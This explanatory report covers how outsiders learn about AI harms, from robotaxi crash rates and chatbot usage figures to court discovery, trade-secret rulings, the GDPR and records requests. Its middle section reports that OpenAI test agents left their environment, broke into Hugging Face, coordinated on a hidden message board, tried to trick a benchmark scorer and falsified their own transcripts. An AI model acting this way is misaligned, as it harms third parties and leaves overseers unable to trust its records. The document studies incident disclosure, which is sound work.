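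Compulsory reports have some of the same problems as news stories. A car's manufacturer and its operator may both report the same crash, so analysts have to remove duplicates. A company whose cars automatically send it crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, so the reports alone cannot show whose cars are safer.

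### From crashes to a rate

Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. A raw count of deaths would hide much of that improvement because people fly far more now.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published a similar comparison. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that the comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

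The figures below are invented, apart from Waymo's mileage, but they show how such a result comes about:

| | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in injury crashes | 189 | 2,650 known to police |
| Miles driven | 270 million | 1,000 million |
| Rate per million miles | 0.7 | 2.65 |
| Rate after adding crashes that police never heard about | 0.7 | 3.9 |

Dividing 0.7 by 3.9 gives 0.18, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower.

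Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records in the areas where its cars operate. They divide the number of passenger vehicles in crashes by official estimates of the miles passenger vehicles drove, and give more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They count vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars, and the mileage estimate includes the miles of both.

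The last row of the table adjusts for crashes that are not reported to police. Waymo has to report even minor injuries, but many human drivers never call the police. NHTSA has estimated that police do not hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers divide the police figure by 0.68. With the invented figures, this adjustment changes the result from 74% fewer injury crashes to 82% fewer. Some adjustment is clearly right, but the national estimate may be wrong for a particular city.

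Critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk or exhausted and cars without modern safety equipment. If sober drivers in new cars crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's advantage over them in this example would be 64%. The fairer comparison depends on the question. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis make its streets safer should compare them with the drivers they replace, while an engineer may want to know whether they match a careful driver.

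Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was below the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is another application of the rule of three. Waymo's total is close to that distance, but one of its cars was in a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was not to blame, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include this one.

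Crash rates also leave out harm that happens without a crash. The AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports and has gaps, includes some of these cases. Between May and July it added at least six entries about Waymo, and only one of their titles mentions a collision with a person. In one of the others, a car reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. In another, a car reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away.

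Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so anyone can recount them, and Waymo risks a penalty if it leaves one out. Other researchers can use state crash records to calculate a different crash rate for human drivers. The mileage is harder to check because Waymo supplies the figures, although California requires robotaxi companies to report data on their trips. Tesla calculates crash rates for its driver-assistance software from mileage data that only Tesla holds, so outsiders cannot rework those rates to compare, for example, driving on the same kinds of road.

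### What to divide by for chatbots and agents

Chatbots and agents have no agreed unit of use, as cars have the mile, and the choice of unit can change how safe a system looks. Suppose an agent takes 100 unauthorised actions in a month in which it completes 200,000 tasks and makes 10 million tool calls. That is 500 per million tasks, but only 10 per million tool calls, and a company could truthfully quote the smaller number. For a chatbot, it may make sense to measure wrong answers per conversation, but people at risk of suicide are better measured as a share of users, because one person may have hundreds of conversations.

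Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hold most of the usage figures for the services they run. A business that uses an agent may also know how many invoices the agent paid or how many customers it answered. There may be no overall count for models that people download and run on their own computers. Outsiders would also need a comparison, such as how often human clerks pay the wrong account, but few employers publish that.

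In some settings, a public institution already knows the total needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. For example, the AI Incident Database often records lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. Courts know how many briefs they receive, so researchers could pick 1,000 at random, check every citation and calculate the rate of false citations without any help from an AI company. They could not calculate the error rate of the AI tools this way, because they would not know how many of the 1,000 lawyers had used one.

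## How did outsiders learn what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face?

News-based collections of AI incidents can only include what somebody has disclosed. This was true in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not whose it was. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event.

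### Who learned what, and from whom

Most of these dates come from Forlini and from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call security staff | Agents in a hacking test were using internal software as a message board | A monitoring alert |
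| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken control of that software | An alert after the software failed |
| 16 July | The public | An autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's notice, based on its own forensics |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They were probably investigating the same intruder | Comparing records |
| 21 July | The public | The agents were OpenAI's and ran on two of its models | OpenAI's first notice |
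| 29 July | The public | How the break-in looked from Hugging Face's side, with code and system records | Hugging Face's technical report |
| 5 August | The audience at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had used message boards since May, and had gone on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | A talk by OpenAI staff |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI staff had seen several warning signs before the attack | OpenAI's technical report |
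| 26 August | The public | About 700 agents took part, and some falsified their records | A report by METR and Redwood Research |
| By 8 September | The EU's AI Office | OpenAI considered the event worth reporting as a serious incident | A report from OpenAI |

Hugging Face's notice did not identify the model behind the attack, according to *The Courtesy Regime*, a newsletter essay. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

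On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about odd activity in its own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name and the outside account that held the files in its own investigation.

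Most changes to the public account were additions. The first notice attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI first disclosed the message board at Black Hat. It did not explain what its staff had done about the early signs until the 26 August report. In June, the on-call staff had traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. In July, responders took the damaged software offline, but the managers in charge of incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were inside Hugging Face's systems four days later.

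OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Different people at the company had seen different parts of the problem, so even a candid notice in July might have left out much of it.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account from anyone outside the two companies. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organizations are AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI did not pay the three researchers but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

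The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. They also could not query the unreleased model, which OpenAI had locked away.

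The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Main evidence | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more, and a dump of 1.2 million message-board entries that arrived late on the last day | Too little about how OpenAI had chosen the data to be confident |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and dump, with more time to analyse them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
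| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | They had nearly all the relevant activity, and some transcripts contained false entries |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators needed to know what the selection left out. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent behind only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated its coverage at roughly 30%.

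For the last visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the relevant dates that matched a simple search for the board. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 to an agent in the new set. Because some transcripts end early or have gaps, the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, so this check would miss any agents a company had removed from both. It did show, though, that the earlier selection was badly incomplete.

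The investigators had no power to demand the missing data. On 3 August they proposed a much broader collection, but OpenAI said the rest would take substantial time to assemble and preferred to go ahead with what it had. In their next draft, the investigators warned readers that they might be missing important events. Five days after receiving that draft, OpenAI invited them back to examine a fuller set of data. Their freedom to publish a list of the missing data may have helped them almost as much as a right to demand it would have.

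The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from the moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each one from neighbouring times. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

### What the investigation added

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. After piecing these together, the investigators counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

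The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents could already work out the strings, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting them. This corrected news reports, which commonly said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

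OpenAI's report, published the same day, gives more weight to the idea that Hugging Face might hold solutions. The two accounts overlap, because Wijk and colleagues judged that about 30% of agents were mainly looking for solutions or for other agents' attempts, and that the motives were often hard to separate. Both accounts depend partly on the agents' written reasoning, which is not always reliable.

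Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### Transcripts with false entries

Many agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the string in the wrong way, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents developed ways to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain entries falsified like this.

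In one falsified log entry, an agent appears to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". Anyone who knows the command can see that the result doesn't match it. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests like this one. An agent that wanted to deceive a careful reader would have made the result match the command. The investigators could not rule out that some agents had done so, but they thought it unlikely because they would have expected to find some moderately convincing fakes too.

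That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how well they searched. Their search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that started the message board, so 7% is best read as a minimum. They found no agent that had rewritten earlier entries, though many were inclined to.

In the *Hearsay* experiments, a separate record exposed most of the altered logs. In the Hugging Face case, the message board was a partial second record, since agents announced their successes and shared their tools on it. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the computers that ran it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board, because they had little reason to and had failed when they tried earlier. Hugging Face's own records were harder for the agents to reach, and OpenAI didn't control them. Wijk and colleagues relied partly on those records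 to work out the technical details of the attack.

### Letting AI do the reading

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked selected passages by hand.

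Some of the errors were serious. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, the summary did not make the deception clear.

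GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators were using it to examine the conduct of other copies of itself. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. It would have been useful to have another company's model check at least a sample of its analysis, although that model would have needed access to confidential transcripts.

The count of 700 attackers came from one of these AI searches, so it is less certain than a human count. The finding that hundreds of agents took part is much safer, because it would hold even if the count contained many errors. Claims that something never happened, such as that no agent warned a human, are more fragile, because one overlooked passage could disprove them.

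### Objections to the terms

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack, so they could not ask why staff had let the June test continue. OpenAI's report covers some of these subjects, but Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

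In an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), Zhang Ying objects that OpenAI avoids the question of its safety culture in its report, and that a company's audit of itself is not enough to hold it to account. The objection seems right about the company's conduct, but the outside investigation of the agents' conduct went well beyond a self-audit.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version of the report had more than 100, and it cut details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The investigators stated that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but a later investigator could check the claim.

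Forlini also found that OpenAI's own report omits the exact prompt the agents received. The METR and Redwood report says only that the agents were told to use the specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail. This shows that nobody had asked for the attack, but other researchers would need the full wording to repeat the test.

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an "excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and finding data. They also admitted that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

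*The Courtesy Regime* claims that the public knows about such failures only because someone volunteered the information. This is largely true here, but Hugging Face had already published its own evidence, so by 20 July OpenAI could no longer count on keeping the incident private. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had no second company to learn from.

### Did any law require a report?

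Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered the incident to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising because most of the law's triggers require injury, death or catastrophe, and the published accounts describe stolen credentials, copied code and access to private data.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it is harder to say whether the falsified transcripts qualify. The agents seem to have been trying to fool an automatic scorer, and it is doubtful that their small tests materially raised the risk of catastrophe, as the law requires. No one can tell whether this trigger applies without examining the records closely, and California could consider it only because the investigators had returned in mid-August and found the entries.

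State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, including a model acting without a user's request. The requirement only covered incidents that raised the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the bill applied. On 18 September, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom had ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047.

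OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

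That wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it may be too narrow. It would leave out the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the tip exposed nobody's secrets. It would also leave out agents taking over OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI is not a third party. OpenAI separately proposes stronger security throughout development, which might prevent such a takeover but would not help outsiders learn of one.

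In the EU, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the Act required the report. The filing doesn't prove that it was required, since a cautious company may report an incident the law doesn't cover. The European Commission also says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal.

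The disagreement is partly about whether the Act covers unreleased models. Zhang points out that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. OpenAI may not have been able to rely on the exclusion, because it sells one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public. Its argument would be stronger if only the research model had taken part.

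It is also unclear whether the harm was serious enough. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, so the closest category may be "serious harm to property", though it is debatable whether that includes stolen credentials and copied code. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined. The Commission's non-binding guidelines give Bastians and Herbosch some support because they include cybersecurity breaches.

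The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, after the attack, and confirmed on 29 August that it had sent information requests to OpenAI and other developers. *Hugging-Face-Hack* (Stegmüller, 2026) reports that the AI Office has also demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during cybersecurity tests. The Act allows fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission can go beyond the seven questions OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood. It could ask why the June test continued, though it does not have to publish the answer.

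## How do courts get evidence about an AI system?

Someone who sues a company can demand data from it, within limits that a judge sets, whereas the investigators from METR and Redwood Research could only ask OpenAI for data. During discovery, the stage before trial in an American civil case, each side can require documents, data and testimony from the other. The material must be relevant to the dispute and in proportion to what is at stake. A judge can fine a company that disobeys an order, bar it from using certain evidence or, in extreme cases, decide the suit against it. Most European courts give the parties much narrower powers, which is one reason so much evidence about AI companies comes from the United States.

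| Step | What it involves | How voluntary disclosure differs |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | A company must keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit | A company can usually delete what it would rather not publish |
| Requests for documents and data | The opponent chooses what to ask for | The company chooses |
| Deposition | A witness answers the opponent's questions under oath | Nobody swears to a blog post |
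| Expert inspection | The opponent's experts examine code or data, often in a locked room | The company picks the examiner and can end the visit |
| Protective order | A judge limits who may see the material and what they may do with it | Anyone can read what a company publishes |

Compelled evidence is therefore usually fuller than what a company publishes, but far fewer people see it.

### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

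The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build AI products, and other publishers brought similar suits. OpenAI relies on fair use, a rule of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The two sides disagree about how often ChatGPT repeats articles to its users, a question that only OpenAI's logs of real conversations could settle.

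When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising discovery, to stop the erasures. Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

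OpenAI objected that it already held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. That is true only if people delete chats for reasons unrelated to the case. Wang (2025), in a second *Order*, described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. Suppose 100 in every million chats reproduce an article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. About 56 per million of the remaining chats would reproduce an article, and a larger sample of them would not correct this underestimate.

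Sidney Stein, the district judge in the case, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. Nobody had yet measured whether users were deleting chats for that reason.

OpenAI called the order an overreach that broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), Wang replied that the order was temporary and the data would not become public. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company still stores some data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team can open.

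The publishers also wanted to analyse logs that OpenAI had kept. They asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected the proposal and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026.

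National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains Stein's reasoning. Conversations that copy nothing are still relevant, because fair use depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and the existing protective order were enough to protect them. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, which Stein considered different because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

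That last reason is the weakest, since few users would have expected a newspaper's experts to read their chats. Removing names also doesn't hide the identity of someone who describes an unusual job and a rare illness. The restrictions on access probably protect users more. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied and that its controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

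In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), so they could contain more copying than later logs. Their existence had only recently become known, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026).

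### Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that its own expert found 24 of the 20 million conversations reproduced the publishers' text word for word, or 1.2 per million. OpenAI says that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, and that the longest passage anyone identified had 43 words.

If the sample is sound, it is strong evidence that ChatGPT rarely recites articles to ordinary users. But at the same rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies. The figure also excludes close paraphrases, which are part of the publishers' complaint.

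In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, which they say is unsound (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and removed so much text from the rest that those logs were "unusable". OpenAI replied that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

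The same motion describes an inspection of OpenAI's training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court it had no efficient way to search the data. Wang had OpenAI set up a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The publishers say an OpenAI witness revealed, when questioned under oath for a second time, in April 2026, that the company had been able to run such searches all along. If they are right, they spent many months on work that OpenAI could have done for them. A judge deciding what is proportionate has to rely heavily on the company's account of what it holds and how hard it is to search.

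Lawsuits give each side a reason to check the other's evidence. OpenAI discovered that the publishers' lawyers had cited a study without disclosing that they had helped fund it. The publishers withdrew the study after OpenAI complained to the court.

In September both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on the main questions without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that a trial could follow in 2027. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

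### What Adam Raine's parents found

A suit over one person's injury may depend on a single user's chat history. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. They sued OpenAI in August.

According to their complaint, ChatGPT often urged Adam to seek help, but it also gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from leaving a sign of his plans where his family would see it. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

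OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. It said the excerpts in the complaint needed more context, and filed the fuller chats with the court under seal. The complaint's account and OpenAI's may both be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and do harm in another. A jury would need the full sequence of messages to judge between them.

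The logs showed a failure that a test of single questions would probably have missed. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The parents could read what ChatGPT had told their son because they had his phone. They would still need discovery to learn what OpenAI's staff knew about such conversations and why the software did not end them.

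Other families have less evidence when they sue. In a suit over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, her estate said that OpenAI had declined to provide his full chat history. The estate had to rely largely on conversations he had posted online.

### Trade secrets and a fair hearing

A company may also argue that it should not have to reveal how its program works because that is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. American courts have ruled on this argument in different ways.

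| | *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin, 2016) | Houston teachers' case (federal court in Texas, 2017) | *State v. Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | A prison sentence | Teachers' jobs | A murder trial |
| Program | COMPAS, which predicts reoffending | EVAAS, which rates teachers by their pupils' test results | TrueAllele, which analyses mixed DNA samples |
| Withheld | How the program weighted its inputs | Equations, source code and decision rules | Source code |
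| Result | The secret stayed secret and the sentence stood | The secret stayed secret, but the teachers could challenge the use of the scores | The defence could inspect the code under a protective order |

Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how COMPAS had produced it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court replied that he could check the questionnaire answers and criminal records that went into it, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court let judges keep using the scores but not base the length of a sentence on them. It also required a written warning to judges that, among other things, COMPAS's developer had not disclosed how it weighted the factors.

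Checking the inputs would catch a wrong arrest record, but not a program that gave a correct record too much weight. A judge who reads the warning learns to be careful with the score, but not how far off it might be.

In Houston, the school district did not have the formula behind the teacher scores it used when deciding whom to dismiss. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. Because they had a legally protected interest in their jobs, he let their claim of an unfair procedure go to trial. But he did not order the software company, SAS, to publish anything. If a public body's secret algorithm makes a fair procedure impossible, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

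Smith's solution works when an employer can judge teachers in some other way, but it is harder on a prosecutor whose main evidence is a DNA result. In *Pickett*, the company offered to let the defence inspect the code under supervision and on restrictive terms, and the trial judge refused to order more. The appeal court reversed, holding that the defence needed independent access to test whether the program was reliable enough to use at trial, and that a protective order could guard the company's secrets.

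In an earlier New York case, a federal judge in 2016 let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, inspect the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program written by the city's crime laboratory. Adams found that the program discarded some of the DNA data in certain cases, a step the laboratory had not disclosed to the defence. The laboratory said that the effect on results was small, but a defendant could hardly have tested that claim without knowing that the step existed.

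### Wexler's case against the privilege

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege lets someone withhold evidence even when it is relevant. Where courts recognise a trade-secret privilege, the defendant may have to show that the code is necessary to the defence, which is hard to do before seeing it. A California appeal court applied this requirement in 2015 when it refused a defendant access to TrueAllele's code.

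Wexler accepts that trade secrets deserve protection but thinks ordinary protective orders provide it. Trade-secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking a company's methods, and a defendant's expert is not usually a competitor. A judge could bar an expert who was a competitor, and punish anyone who leaked the code. Judges could still refuse requests that were irrelevant or meant only to harass.

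Companies reply that a court can punish someone for leaking code covered by a protective order but can't undo the leak, and that firms may stop making forensic software if every defendant can ask for the code. They also say that reading the code reveals little. TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, has argued that reading its roughly 170,000 lines would take years, and that scientists can judge the program better by running it on samples with known answers.

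Perlin is right that such tests are the best way to measure how often a program is wrong. But they may not include a sample like the defendant's, and they would not reveal an undisclosed step like the one Adams found. The worry about leaks is a good reason for strict conditions, such as a locked room and a ban on copying, but not for denying a defendant all access. Companies suing each other routinely let the other side's experts inspect their code under such conditions.

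### What Europeans must be told

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects, and they don't have to sue first. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained how far this right goes. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The rating firm, Dun & Bradstreet, would not explain the result properly, citing trade secrecy.

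The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that they would have passed with €200 more monthly income or one fewer missed payment.

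A firm that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests case by case. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. By contrast, the judges in *Loomis* and the SyRI case never saw how the programs worked.

The right gives people an explanation of their own case. That explanation does not show whether the program makes more mistakes about women or immigrants, and a journalist cannot use the right to investigate other people's scores.

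### Sealed, settled and late

The public may not see the evidence that a judge sees. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the publishers' accusation that OpenAI misled the court rests on a deposition that was largely redacted in public documents. OpenAI filed its full October brief under seal and a redacted version for the public, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes. In the public version of OpenAI's September brief, a sentence about the Times's web traffic since ChatGPT's release omits what had happened to that traffic.

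Some of these redactions protect users or real business secrets. But a protective order generally also stops the parties from sharing what they learn with a regulator, a reporter or another injured family, who may each have to gather the same evidence themselves.

A settlement can end a case before the evidence becomes public. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, without announcing the terms, so no jury in her case would hear what the companies had known about the risks. The Houston teachers also settled, in 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, but nobody outside SAS learned whether the scores had been right.

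Families and small charities can rarely afford to litigate for as long as the Times has. It first requested OpenAI's data in February 2024 and was still arguing over the logs two years later. In September 2026, *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported on newly public messages in which ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, called AI products "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers. By then, many publishers had signed licensing deals with OpenAI without seeing those messages.

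Outsiders can ask a judge to unseal evidence. For more than a year, the protective order in the New York DNA case kept the public from seeing the code that Adams had examined. ProPublica asked the court to lift the order, the judge agreed, and ProPublica published the code in October 2017.

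## What do records requests, registers and leaks bring out?

ProPublica needed a judge's help, but outsiders often don't when a public body holds the documents they want. In most democracies, public records laws, also called freedom of information laws, let people request those documents without suing or giving a reason.

### How a records request works

A reporter who wants to know how a welfare office picks people for fraud checks can ask in writing for the contract with the software firm, the staff manual and any tests of the software's accuracy. The office looks for them, decides what the law lets it withhold and sends the rest, often with passages blacked out. American federal agencies and British public bodies generally have 20 working days to reply, though many take much longer. If the office refuses, the reporter can appeal, in some countries to an information commissioner, and eventually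 go to court.

Most records laws allow refusals on similar grounds:

| Ground for refusal | What an agency might withhold about an AI system |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The supplier's code, or how the program weights its inputs |
| Personal privacy | Data about the people the program learned from or scored |
| Law enforcement | The signs of fraud it looks for, in case people learn to avoid them |
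| Internal advice | Drafts and staff opinions on whether to buy it |
| Cost | Anything that would take too long to find (a ground in Britain, for example) |

Records laws generally cover only documents that already exist. An office that never tested its program for bias can truthfully tell a reporter that it has no results, and it doesn't have to run a test to answer the request.

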